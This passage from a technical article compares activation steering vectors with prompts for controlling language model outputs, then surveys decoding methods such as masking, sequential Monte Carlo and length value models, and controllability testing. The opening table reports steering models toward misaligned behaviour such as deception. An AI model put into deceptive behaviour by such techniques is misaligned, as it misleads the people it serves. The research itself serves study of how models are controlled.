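| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Roles, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

SteerEval's result for broad personality targets is consistent with the first row. On the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, difference-in-means vectors scored 2.58 and written prompts scored 2.46. In both studies, a vector made the model express a general disposition about as well as an instruction did.

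The result for roles is less certain. There are many ways to talk like a pirate, so judged by wording it is a coarse attribute, yet the vector trailed the prompt by more than 20 points. Bas and Novak attribute this to the vocabulary and background knowledge that a role requires. But they also report that when they tested different steering strengths, roles and formatting reached the highest peak scores and personality traits peaked lower, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The finding that public figures came last is more reliable because it held in both parts of the study.

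Steered replies could also score high for a trait while losing much of their relevance and coherence. Averaged over all five groups, including formatting, they scored 44.0 out of 100 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompted replies. These averages cover all trials. If those include the strongest settings, which drove both scores close to zero, the averages exaggerate the harm that a well-chosen strength would do. Bas and Novak also steered at only one layer, which may not suit every behaviour.

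Results varied even among simple formatting rules. Vectors could produce double spacing but often did worse than the prompting baseline at producing capital letters. Bas and Novak also found that the distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a behaviour could be steered. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation between that distance and the steered score was −0.045.

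## Why precise targets are harder

A control vector built from averages can make a model sound enthusiastic, but it almost never gets the model to write "hooray". The word may be too rare. A constant push may act at the wrong moments, or one direction may not suit every question. Directions may also not work inside models in the simple way that steering assumes. These explanations can all be partly true, and they call for different remedies.

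### How far a rare attribute moves the distribution

Suppose the base model produces an attribute with probability p. Conditioning on the attribute then multiplies the probability of each text that has it by 1/p. The standard measure of such a change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between a text's new and old probabilities. That ratio is the same for every text with the attribute, so:

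distance moved = log₂(1/p) bits

Each bit represents a doubling in probability. Steering toward an attribute that 30 percent of replies already have takes about 1.7 bits. Steering toward one that appears in 0.1 percent of replies takes about 10 bits, a thousandfold increase in probability.

No method can always produce the attribute for less. For any distribution Q in which every text has the attribute:

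distance of Q from the base model = log₂(1/p) + distance of Q from the conditioned distribution

The last term is never negative, so a method can use fewer bits only if it sometimes fails. Succeeding in half of all replies takes at least 0.13 bits for the 30 percent attribute and 4.0 bits for the 0.1 percent one.

A flaw in a control vector also does more damage when the target is rare. Raising a token's probability from 30 to 50 percent means adding 0.85 to its logit, while raising it from 0.1 to 50 percent means adding 6.9. Suppose that for every 1 the vector adds to the logit of the target word "hooray", it also adds 0.5 to the logit of some irrelevant word. The smaller increase then multiplies the irrelevant word's odds against unaffected words by 1.5, and the larger one by about 32. Real logits don't rise in strict proportion to steering strength, but a slightly wrong direction could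 still work well for a common attribute and ruin the reply before a rare word became likely.

Some evidence fits this account. The exact markers that Xu and colleagues tested in SteerEval were also rare. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that vectors carried over best to altered prompts when the model already tended toward the behaviour. That is a problem because people mostly want vectors for behaviours that a model does not normally show.

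But written prompts scored about 3 out of 4 for the same markers on the same models, and the base model's p is the same whichever method one uses. The models can evidently produce these markers even though they are rare in the base model. "Hooray" does stop being rare once the prompt asks for it, but that doesn't explain why a vector fails to put the model into a similar state.

A single vector can hold enough information to specify a long text exactly, so limited capacity doesn't explain why precise targets are harder. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used gradient descent to train a separate vector for each of many sentences. When they added a sentence's vector at a middle layer of GPT-2 (117 million parameters), the model reproduced the sentence perfectly, for sentences of up to 128 tokens. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens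 into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), one trained input vector made Llama 3.1 8B reproduce a text of 1,568 tokens, and a single vector could also store nearly 800 random tokens. Even at ten bits per token, 800 random tokens contain 8,000 bits, compared with 10 for "hooray".

However, each of these vectors reproduces one fixed text. A control vector has to make the model include "hooray" in sensible answers to questions that were not used to create the vector.

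### A constant push and a word that should appear once

Imagine that steering gives each of the 200 tokens in a reply the same chance q of being the marker, regardless of what came before. Then:

P(exactly one marker) = 200 × q × (1 − q)^199

The best choice of q is 1/200, or 0.5 percent, and it produces exactly one marker in only 37 percent of replies. Another 37 percent have no marker, and 26 percent have two or more. Getting at least one marker in 95 percent of replies requires a q of about 1.5 percent. Replies then contain three markers on average, and only 15 percent have exactly one.

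Now suppose the push stops as soon as the first marker appears. With the same q of 1.5 percent, 95 percent of replies would contain exactly one marker, and this improvement comes entirely from making the push depend on the text so far.

This calculation is idealised, because a real model's next word depends on the text it has already written. After writing "hooray", the model may avoid the word or, as steered models often do, get stuck repeating it. Unlike a vector added at the very end of the model, one added in the middle can also favour different words at different steps. This made a large difference when Subramani and colleagues added trained vectors at every step to reproduce target sentences. Vectors added just before the output gave a BLEU score of 6.72 out of 100, while vectors added at layer 6 of 12 scored 100.

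The effect of written instructions also varies from token to token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured what a steering prompt does to each token by running the same reply through a model with and without the prompt and subtracting the activations. In Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt for sycophancy changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others. They saw similar patterns with other attributes and models.

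They then trained vectors to imitate this, with a strength that depends on the activation at each token:

new activation = activation + α × max(0, w · activation + b) × v

Here v is the direction, α is the overall steering strength, and w and b are trained numbers that determine where to push. If w · activation + b is −2 at one token and 3 at the next, the first gets no push and the second gets a push of 3αv. The training examples included only replies in which the prompt had worked. The resulting vectors beat existing activation methods on three benchmarks, and the best versions compared well with prompting on AxBench and on persona traits. Neither of those tests measures whether a marker appears exactly once, so the results are better evidence for varying the strength in general than for this particular use of it.

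Other evidence suggests that steering doesn't have to coincide with the behaviour it targets. Zhu and Zhu applied ordinary vectors for only a short span, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, steering even that one token often kept much of the control of continuous steering, with less harm to the model's other abilities. Brief steering also worked for the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. Later tokens can attend to the altered activations, and the first few steered words become context for the rest, so brief steering can work somewhat like an instruction.

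Timing is therefore a problem for a vector that acts as a fixed preference for a word, but not all vectors act that way. The timing explanation also predicts a different failure from the one observed, because a constant push that is strong enough should produce too many markers. SteerEval required only that the marker be present, and the difference-in-means vectors almost never produced it, even at strengths that damaged the reply.

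### One direction for every question

A difference in means also assumes that roughly the same shift suits every question. Suppose one question needs a shift of (1, 0) and another needs (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5). At a strength of 2 it becomes (1, 1), which gives each question the full shift it needs but adds an unwanted shift of the same size. If the two questions need (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the average is zero, so changing the strength has no effect.

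*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* gives a toy classification problem in which adding a fixed vector is not enough, but adding one that depends on the current activation works. The more flexible method needs more data than the fixed vector when the task is easy.

Exact markers may plausibly have this problem. "Hooray" follows naturally from good news, but in an answer about tax forms the model would first have to mention some good news. Likewise, "(i.e.," has to follow a phrase worth restating. The shift that leads to the marker could therefore easily differ between questions.

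The best-known evidence on averaging concerns broader behaviours. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that appeared more widely in February 2026, Braun (2025) studied why vectors work for some behaviours and fail for others. He used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions, each set about one disposition, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each set, he averaged 250 activation differences at layer 13 to make a steering vector, then tested it on 500 other questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behaviour.

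Two measurements taken before steering predicted which vectors would work. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the final vector, which is their average. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for those at right angles. When the differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, which makes the final vector shorter than a typical difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as the final vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

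The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the vector:

separability = distance between the group averages / typical spread within a group

If the groups overlap heavily, adding the vector leaves many activations on the wrong side. Braun also found that other directions, fitted to tell the groups apart, separated them completely even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he tested these directions on the same 1,000 activations used to fit them. Each activation contains 4,096 numbers, and with so many dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups of that size.

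Braun concludes that a constant shift is too simple for some behaviours. The evidence comes from one 2023 model answering multiple-choice questions, and he acknowledges that correlations do not establish the cause. The evidence also compares broad dispositions with one another, so it does not show that differences for "hooray" agree less than differences for enthusiasm do.

Another experiment in the thesis may be more relevant to exact markers. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt. Some already contained the chosen answer, while others contained only instructions or examples that encouraged it. For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. He suggests one possible reason is that a model's activations just before it gives an answer differ from those just after.

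This distinction barely affected his results, since no prompt type was consistently better. It could matter more when the target is a single word. Suppose two 100-token answers differ only in a two-token marker. If a method averages over every token, the marker's activations make up only 2 percent of the average, and they come from a model that has just read the marker rather than one about to write it. Vectors built from prompts that ask for a word avoid both problems. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* used such vectors on four models and improved compliance with requests about format, length and the inclusion of particular words. Testing the same method on SteerEval's markers would show how much of the failure comes from how the vectors were built.

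Zhu and Zhu's proof about prompts and vectors gives another reason to expect precise targets to be harder. For one attention head, a shift that exactly imitates an added prompt token in one context also imitates it exactly in a set of related contexts. Outside that set, the possible error grows with distance from it. Imitating a longer prompt can shrink the set, and in their measurements longer prompts were generally harder to match. A vector may therefore replace a one-word instruction such as "formally" in more contexts than it could replace a detailed instruction.

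### GRACE and the cost of finding a good setting

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, studied the same kind of disagreement on newer models and in written replies. (Rank-1 steering means adding a single direction.) They tested 20 concepts, including humour, moralising and constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge, on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences per layer. Their procedure, called GRACE, computes a ratio from these differences:

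granularity = average similarity between differences from the same question / average similarity between all differences

If differences from the same question have an average cosine similarity of 0.6, and all differences together have an average of 0.5, the granularity is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. A value well above 1 means that different instructions produce similar directions for the same question, but the direction changes from one question to the next.

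Granularity in GRACE is the spread of directions across questions. Despite the name, it does not measure how fine-grained an attribute is, meaning how few wordings satisfy it. Robertson and colleagues say that concepts with high granularity tend to be specific, but the two are only loosely related, as some of their results for Gemma 3 27B show. Both scores in the table are out of 100 and average the ratings for the concept and for coherence.

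| Concept | Granularity | Best control vector | Average of five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making things up | 0.73 | 91.3 | 89.6 |
| Talking about encryption | 0.74 | 90.0 | 89.2 |
| Evil | 1.02 | 79.8 | 85.6 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1.06 | 81.9 | 86.1 |
| Using many numbers | 1.15 | 87.8 | 83.1 |
| Citing books and media | 1.18 | 87.6 | 89.5 |

Encryption, a narrow subject, has one of the lowest values, while evil, a general disposition, has a higher one. None of the 20 concepts requires an exact phrase or count. The comparison with prompts also slightly favours the vectors, because the vectors' score is the best of many settings tried on the test questions.

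Across the three models, granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best score that steering reached and 0.44 with the number of trials needed to get 95 percent of the way to it. (The main text gives a rank correlation of 0.37 for the second relationship.) Each correlation accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Both rest on 60 results from the same 20 concepts, so there are fewer than 60 independent cases.

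Disagreement among the five instruction pairs can also lower the ratio, so the ratio doesn't measure only turning between questions. The average over all differences includes cases where the same instructions are used with two different questions, and these are likely to be similar. Half of the concepts on Gemma 3 27B have values below 1, which would be odd if the ratio measured only turning.

GRACE's more practical result is a way to shorten the search for where to steer. Each trial tests one layer at one strength and scores 100 replies. Robertson and colleagues limited the search to the 15 layers where the differences agreed most, measured at the end of the prompt. This cut the average number of trials from 13.7 to 8.2, a reduction they report as 39.8 percent, and changed the best score by only 0.16 points on average. The limit noticeably hurt the result in 8 of the 60 cases.

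The Golden Gate Bridge, probably the most specific of the 20 concepts, was sensitive to these choices. On Gemma 3 27B, a few very large activation differences dominated the average, and giving every difference the same length raised the score by 6.5 points. On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted search skipped the layers that worked best, which lowered the score by 9.1 points. A single standard recipe would have made this concept look harder to steer than it is.

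Even a good search does not work for every concept. The score is a plain average, so a coherent reply with no trace of the concept gets nearly 50. The best vector for evil on Gemma 2 2B scored 55.3, so it may have hardly steered the model.

### One vector, four tasks

Searching over strengths makes most sense if a larger strength gives more of the same attribute. Hewitt's note of November 2026 shows that this assumption can fail badly. He trained a single direction that steers common language models toward four tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. Each strength steered only toward its own task.

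The note is an argument against the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in their activations. A common version of the hypothesis adds that a longer vector should mean a stronger presence of the concept, and that adding two vectors should combine their concepts. The four-task vector is a counterexample to the first claim, and the pair of vectors whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task is a counterexample to the second.

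Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with these strange properties, so one could object that they may be weak evidence about vectors computed in the usual way. He replies that averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that trained vectors generally steer better. He argues that anyone who thinks some vectors are more natural should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes his examples.

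That is a fair demand, but the experiments show only that such vectors exist, not how often an ordinary vector changes its meaning as the strength rises. In AxBench, the score for the concept rose fairly steadily with strength at later layers, so the simple picture is often good enough over the range of strengths people use.

Successful steering also doesn't prove that a vector represents the concept. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers. If a vector represents a concept, decomposing it with a sparse autoencoder should reveal that concept's feature. The right feature was among the top 20 no more than 0.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The autoencoder could account for part of this result, since the automatic labels on its features are often poor.

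Nonlinear processing would explain the gap between broad and precise targets only if it affected precise targets more. It might, because a model may store some exact properties in a form that is hard to read from its activations. Yang and Klein suspected this of metre and rhyme when PPLM failed to write couplets. None of these experiments compares the effect of nonlinear processing on broad and precise targets.

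### No usable direction, or one that is costly to find

Braun and Robertson et al. examine similar geometry but disagree about what it means. Braun takes an unreliable vector as a sign that no single direction approximates the behaviour well, and concludes that a more flexible kind of intervention is needed. Robertson et al. argue that a useful direction often exists and that the main obstacle is finding it.

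Their search covered layers and strengths, but the direction always came from some form of averaging. Robertson and colleagues tried three ways to correct for variation between questions on eight concepts. Reweighting the instructions changed the score by 0.1 points, dropping the least consistent pair lowered it by 0.7, and steering along the main direction in which the questions differed lowered it by 18.8. They conclude that no way of building a single vector can remove this variation. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their claim that the problem is mostly one of search. It also goes further than the evidence, because none of the three attempts trained a vector for the task.

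SteerEval's trained vectors are the most direct evidence on exact targets. Using the same examples, RePS partly succeeded where the difference in means had failed, so averaging had missed a direction that worked much better. But RePS still did worse than written prompts, and the results don't show whether a better vector could close the remaining gap.

An experiment to settle this would train vectors directly for exact markers and use a written prompt to show that the model can do the task. It would increase the training budget step by step, try every layer and several random starting points, and score each vector on new questions. It would also use the same budgets to train a vector whose strength varies from token to token and an intervention whose direction varies with the question.

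| Result on new questions as the budget grows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The fixed vector approaches the prompt | A usable direction exists but is costly to find |
| The fixed vector levels off, and varying its strength closes the gap | Timing |
| Only varying the direction closes the gap | No single direction suits every question |
| Nothing closes the gap | The tested interventions are too limited, or the search is still inadequate |

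To separate the effect of precision from that of rarity, the experiment should test exact words that are common and broad attributes that the model rarely shows. It should also report scores on the training questions. If a fixed vector works on those questions but fails on new ones, it needs more varied training examples. If it fails even on the training questions, while a separate vector for each question works, that is much stronger evidence against a shared direction.

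A failed search can't prove that a direction doesn't exist, but failure from several starting points is stronger evidence, at least when the same search is known to work on easier targets. Subramani and colleagues trained vectors to reproduce 64 sentences from books, starting from eight random points for each sentence. All eight attempts succeeded for 63 of the sentences. If a search that reliable still found no shared vector for "hooray", Braun's explanation would become much more likely.

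## What to use when the target is precise

Someone who needs an exact word in a reply, such as "hooray", can start by asking for it in the prompt rather than waiting for a better control vector. Written prompts scored about 3 out of 4 on SteerEval's exact markers. The next step is to check for the word with a program. If it is often missing, the best remedy depends on whether a program can detect the problem while the model is still writing or only once the text is finished.

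### Checking finished drafts

Rejection sampling generates complete drafts until one passes. If each draft passes with probability p, this takes 1/p drafts on average, which is 3.3 when p is 30 percent and 1,000 when p is 0.1 percent. The chance that at least one of n drafts passes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With eight drafts, that chance is 94 percent when p is 30 percent and 0.8 percent when p is 0.1 percent.

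A better prompt is usually the easiest way to raise p. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models could use a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing", while chatting with a learner of English. With a short prompt, 32.0 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's drafts passed. A longer prompt that explained the construction and gave examples raised this to 92.8 percent, which cuts the expected number of drafts from 3.1 to 1.1. For the smaller Qwen 2 0.5B, the pass rate rose from 12.8 to 36.0 percent, and the expected number of drafts fell from 7.8 to 2.8. However, filtering won't undo any side effects of the longer prompt, because the model generates every draft with that prompt.

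An average pass rate can also hide hard cases. If half of all requests have a p of 60 percent and the other half 0.1 percent, the average p is 30 percent, but the average number of drafts needed is about 500. This may explain why extra drafts helped Llama less than the formula predicts. With the short prompt, at least one of eight drafts should have passed 95 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 73 percent. A practical system therefore needs a limit on the number of drafts and a plan for what to do when none passes.

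Best-of-n generates a fixed number of drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, so it suits properties that come in degrees. If the score comes from an exact counter, extra drafts never move the result further from the target. A learned scorer is riskier, because a larger pool contains more unusual drafts and the scorer wrongly rates some of them highly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used a learned scorer to choose among up to 512 of Llama 3.2 3B's answers to each question. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with all 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

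Their remedy is to penalise unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the scorer's internal activations on ordinary answers, so its errors are larger on unusual ones:

adjusted score = original score − λ × prediction error

With 512 answers, this gave 81.1 percent on grade-school mathematics but only 11.0 percent on the hard reasoning tasks. Ignoring the original score and picking the answer with the smallest prediction error gave 22.1 percent on those tasks, so using the original score made the results worse there.

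Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-n is optimal under mild conditions if n is well chosen and the goal is to produce answers that a judge prefers. If n is too large, best-of-n can still select answers that the scorer wrongly rates highly, so it makes sense to choose n on test prompts graded by people or by a different scorer.

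### Forbidding tokens that break the rule

A program can detect violations of some rules as soon as they happen. If an email must never mention a price, for example, the program can forbid digits and currency signs throughout. This technique, called masking, sets the logit of each forbidden token to minus infinity, so its probability is zero.

For more complex rules, such as the grammar of a programming language, the mask allows a token only if the resulting text could still be completed in a valid way, and the model can stop only when the text is valid. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that any text the model finishes must obey the rule. This guarantee is stronger than any that a discriminator or control vector offers, and it holds however poor the model is.

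The guarantee covers only the form of finished text. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the model may never finish and that the content may be wrong. This makes masks a poor way to require a phrase. An email without "hooray" could always include it later, so the mask can only prevent the model from ending the email before the word appears. The model might keep writing indefinitely without using it.

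Masking can also lead the model into text that it would hardly ever write. Suppose an email must open with "Dear Ms Chen" or "Hello Ms Chen". The model starts with "Dear" 60 percent of the time and "Hello" 40 percent of the time. After "Dear" it almost always writes "Sir", and continues with "Ms Chen" only 1 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent after "Hello". Both first words can lead to a valid opening, so the mask leaves their probabilities alone, and 60 percent of emails start with "Dear". Among the valid openings that the model writes without a mask, the share is:

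0.6 × 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 1.6 percent

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) attributes this distortion to the mask checking only the text so far. A mask acts as a discriminator that gives a token a score of 1 if a valid ending is possible, even a very unlikely one. Backtracking, as in VGB, is one way to escape the resulting dead ends. Someone who can train the model's weights could also use reinforcement learning to adapt the model to the mask, as *GrammarRL* (2026) does.

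### Keeping several drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the distortion by writing several drafts in parallel and moving effort to the promising ones. Each draft starts with a weight of 1, and the program repeats three steps:

1. Extend each unfinished draft by one token.
2. Multiply its weight by the ratio of its new score to its old score. The score is a rough estimate of how likely the finished text is to meet the target.
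3. If a few drafts hold most of the weight, draw a new set at random from the current drafts, in proportion to their weights. Good drafts get copied, poor ones tend to disappear, and all the weights become equal again.

The program decides when to redraw by computing the effective number of drafts:

effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Four drafts with weights of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 have an effective number of 1.5. A common rule is to redraw when the effective number falls below half the actual number. The threshold here is 2, so this rule calls for a redraw, in which the first draft would get 3.2 of the four places on average.

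Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, combine this procedure with masks. At each step, they also multiply a draft's weight by the total probability of the tokens the mask allows. In the greeting example, this total is 0.01 after "Dear" and 0.9 after "Hello". With enough drafts, the reweighting restores the correct share of 1.6 percent.

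The tests used Llama 3.1 8B with 10 drafts. For writing database queries, accuracy was 53.1 percent without steering, 55.9 percent with a mask and 62.0 percent with the full method. For expressing a goal in a formal planning language, accuracy was 6.3, 8.6 and 41.9 percent. The second task benefited more because the program could check each partial answer by running a simulation. A mask would need to run that simulation for every token in the vocabulary, which would be too slow, but running it for 10 drafts is practical.

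Even a simple mask can be slow if the program has to test every token in the vocabulary. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes a more efficient way to draw valid tokens that still computes the weights the correction needs.

Sequential Monte Carlo also works for ordinary sentences, and Xefteri and colleagues used it to get their results with syntax trees. McCurdy and colleagues used it for their grammar constructions, scoring unfinished drafts with a quick text search and checking finished ones with a full parse. With the longer prompt, Qwen 2 0.5B used the requested construction 58 percent of the time with one draft and 98 percent with eight, compared with 82 percent for rejection sampling with eight drafts. (The 58 percent apparently includes drafts that the parser rejected but the grader, GPT-5-nano, accepted, which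 would explain why it is higher than the 36 percent pass rate above.) On a small sample, human raters found that the rate rose from 35 percent with one draft to 98 percent with sixteen.

McCurdy and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B to use between one and six constructions in a single reply. FUDGE averaged 69.1 percent, while sequential Monte Carlo averaged 71.6 percent with 8 drafts and 78.1 percent with 32. FUDGE needed a trained discriminator for each construction. For sequential Monte Carlo, GPT-5.4 wrote the checking programs, though the researchers had to revise eight of them by hand. Replies from sequential Monte Carlo scored 3.0 out of 5 for richness of content, compared with 4.3 for FUDGE. But they scored only 3.1 with a single draft, so the steering does not seem to be the main cause of the low score.

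More drafts take more time and memory. With 32 drafts, Llama 3.1 8B wrote only 60 words a minute, slower than a typical learner reads. Sixteen drafts needed 39 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 16 gigabytes for a single draft. The method can also fail if its early scores are misleading. A search that rewards the word "enjoy" will favour a draft containing "enjoy the sun", which the final parse will reject. If every surviving draft is a copy of that one, they may all fail. Xefteri and colleagues warn that even successful drafts are less varied because they share beginnings.

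A stronger model may make these methods unnecessary. On the most advanced constructions, Llama succeeded 74.6 percent of the time with 16 drafts, while GPT-5.4 succeeded 95.8 percent of the time with only a prompt.

### Hitting an exact length

A program could enforce a length of 200 tokens by preventing the model from stopping earlier and cutting it off at 200, but the text might then end mid-sentence. The model needs to start wrapping up in time. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to estimate how much text remains. This requires no human labels, because the training data are ordinary model outputs, whose lengths a program can count.

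The length value model predicts a number between −1 and 0:

value = −(1 − γ^(tokens remaining))

For Qwen2.5, γ is 0.997, so the value is −0.14 with 50 tokens left and −0.78 with 500 left. This keeps very long texts from dominating training. At each step, the program takes the base model's 15 most likely tokens and predicts the value after each one. It then picks the token whose predicted value is closest to the value for the number of tokens that should remain.

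The April 2026 paper tests this on requests for replies of an exact length, from 32 to 1,024 tokens. Replies are scored out of 100, and one that is 10 percent too long gets 82, while one that is 10 percent too short gets 61. All the results below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Passes | Score | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1 | 30.9 | 71% |
| Best of 8 prompted drafts | 8 | 58.1 | 29% |
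| Length value model | 1 | 64.8 | 44% |
| Repeated revision | 8 | 71.3 | 14% |
| Repeated revision with length value model | 8 | 83.6 | 6% |

In one pass, the length value model scored better than the best of eight drafts but missed the target length by more on average. It probably came close on most requests and badly overshot on a few, since the score can't fall below zero however long a reply is. Having the model revise repeatedly, each time with feedback on how far off its last draft was, corrects many of these misses.

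These scores measure only length. The selection rule also ignores how likely each of the 15 tokens is, which could harm the writing. A version that adjusts the base model's probabilities instead of overriding them preserves quality fairly well. At an average of about 200 tokens, it let Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solve 63 percent of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 6 percent when a program cut answers off. The advantage over a prompt that stated a token limit was much smaller. The 7B model solved 86.3 percent of these problems with the length value model, using an average of 192 tokens, and 81.0 percent with the prompt, using 198.

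Generation takes 1.9 times as long, even though the program skips the length check when the base model is confident about the next token. The method also counts tokens, while people usually ask for words. LingGen can target word counts directly, but it requires training the language model.

### Following a level that changes through the text

A story may need to be calm at first, violent in the middle and calm again at the end. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (November 2026), Wei, Cayley and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 3B through such a sequence for an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. The team's literary artist rated all 529 paragraphs of the novella from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane), and these ratings became the target for the generated story.

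The researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from the calm and stormy paragraphs. They tried 224 combinations of layer and strength and kept eight that were reasonably coherent and together covered the range of intensities. They also trained a linear probe to predict a passage's intensity, on a scale from 0 to 1, from its activations. At each step, the model wrote one continuation with each of the eight settings, and the program kept the one whose predicted intensity was closest to the target.

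This feedback matters because the same setting can produce different intensities. With feedback, the rank correlation between the target and the probe's predictions was 0.96, compared with 0.80 when the program chose the setting in advance and 0.36 when a prompt described the required intensity. The average error with feedback was 0.046, or about half a point on the artist's scale.

The probe both chose the passages and graded them, which favours the feedback method. As a check, the artist rated a shuffled sample without seeing the targets. His ratings correlated with the targets at 0.88 for the feedback method and 0.29 for prompting, so the improvement is real. But part of it must come from having eight continuations to choose from, since prompting had only one. Letting the probe choose among eight prompted continuations would be a fairer comparison.

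A model judge found serious faults, such as repetition, unexplained new characters or a sudden switch to an assistant's voice, in 58 percent of the passages written with feedback and 65 percent of those written with a setting chosen in advance. But the figure was 50 percent without steering and 44 percent with prompting, so much of the problem came from having a small model continue its own text for hundreds of passages.

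Wei and colleagues then trained a second probe to reject faulty passages before the first probe chose among the rest. With the last 100 passages in the model's context, this cut the share of faulty passages to between a half and a third of its previous level, but the correlation with the target fell from 0.96 to 0.79. The first probe had sometimes classified off-story passages as calm, and once the second probe rejected those, few calm passages remained to choose from.

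### Choosing by access, target and cost of failure

The table assumes the operator has already tried a written prompt. "Text only" means access to finished replies, "logits" adds the model's scores for each possible next token, and "weights" adds access to its activations and the ability to train it. An operator with more access can still use the options further to the left.

| Target | Text only | Logits | Weights | If a miss is costly |
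|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase | Search each draft and redraw | Sequential Monte Carlo if p is low | Fine-tune on examples to raise p | Return an error if no draft passes |
| Format or banned words | Check each draft and redraw | Mask, with sequential Monte Carlo if the text suffers | Train the model with the mask | Mask, then check the content separately |
| Grammar or sentence structure | Parse each draft and redraw | Sequential Monte Carlo | Fine-tune on examples | Have a person review the result, since parsers make mistakes |
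| Exact length | Count, then ask for a revision | Length value model, with revisions | Train on numerical targets, as in LingGen | Count the final text and reject any miss |
| Degree of a quality | Score several drafts and keep the closest | Discriminator with a calibrated strength | Control vector at several strengths, with a probe to choose | Use a separate grader and check coherence |

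## Testing whether a model can be controlled, and what the answer means for safety

Remedies for a missed target work only if the model can hit it. If an operator asks for a formality of 0.3 and keeps getting 0.6, better wording might help, or no request might work. GenCtrl, a toolkit that Cheng and colleagues at Apple released in January 2026, uses sampling to try to find out which is the case. It uses control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and power grids. The starting prompt sets the system's initial state, the user's later messages are the inputs, and a scorer measures each reply.

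### Reachability, controllability and calibration

The reachable set contains every attribute value that some allowed input can produce from a given starting prompt. Suppose a conversation opens with "Hello" and the user can then ask for a sentence of any length from one to ten words. If the replies only have 2, 3, 5 or 8 words, those four lengths are the reachable set. A conversation that opens with "Hey" may have a different reachable set.

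A model is controllable over a range of values if it can reach all of them from every starting prompt. A single unusual prompt could make a model fail this definition, so Cheng and colleagues also define a looser version that allows a small share of starting prompts to fail for each value. They set that share at 10 percent in their experiments.

A model that can produce every length from one to ten words could still be poorly calibrated, writing eight words when the user asks for three. In one of the team's tests, the image generators FLUX-s and SDXL produced the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

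For a continuous score such as formality, GenCtrl divides the scale into bins and checks which bins the replies fall into. The formality test uses ten bins, each 0.1 wide.

### How many samples a test needs

Suppose a randomly chosen input produces a reply in a certain bin with probability at least p. The chance that m independent samples all miss that bin is at most (1 − p)^m. With N such bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N × (1 − p)^m. Keeping this below an acceptable risk of error, δ, requires:

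m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

The first term is needed because m samples can fill at most m bins. With δ at 0.05, ten bins and p at 0.05, the formula gives 104 samples for each starting prompt. With 100 bins, the average bin gets only 1 percent of the replies, so p has to be smaller too. Setting it to 0.005 raises the requirement to 1,517. When Cheng and colleagues checked the figure of 104 on Gemma3-4B, about 40 samples were enough, so the formula overestimated the number needed in that case.

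A second formula gives the number of starting prompts, k. It uses the share of prompts that may fail (α), the tolerated error in the resulting set of values (ε) and the risk of exceeding that error (δ):

k ≥ log(ε × δ) / log(1 − α)

With α at 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, this gives 57 starting prompts. If fewer than 90 percent of starting prompts can reach a bin, the chance that all 57 reach it is less than 0.9^57, or about 0.25 percent.

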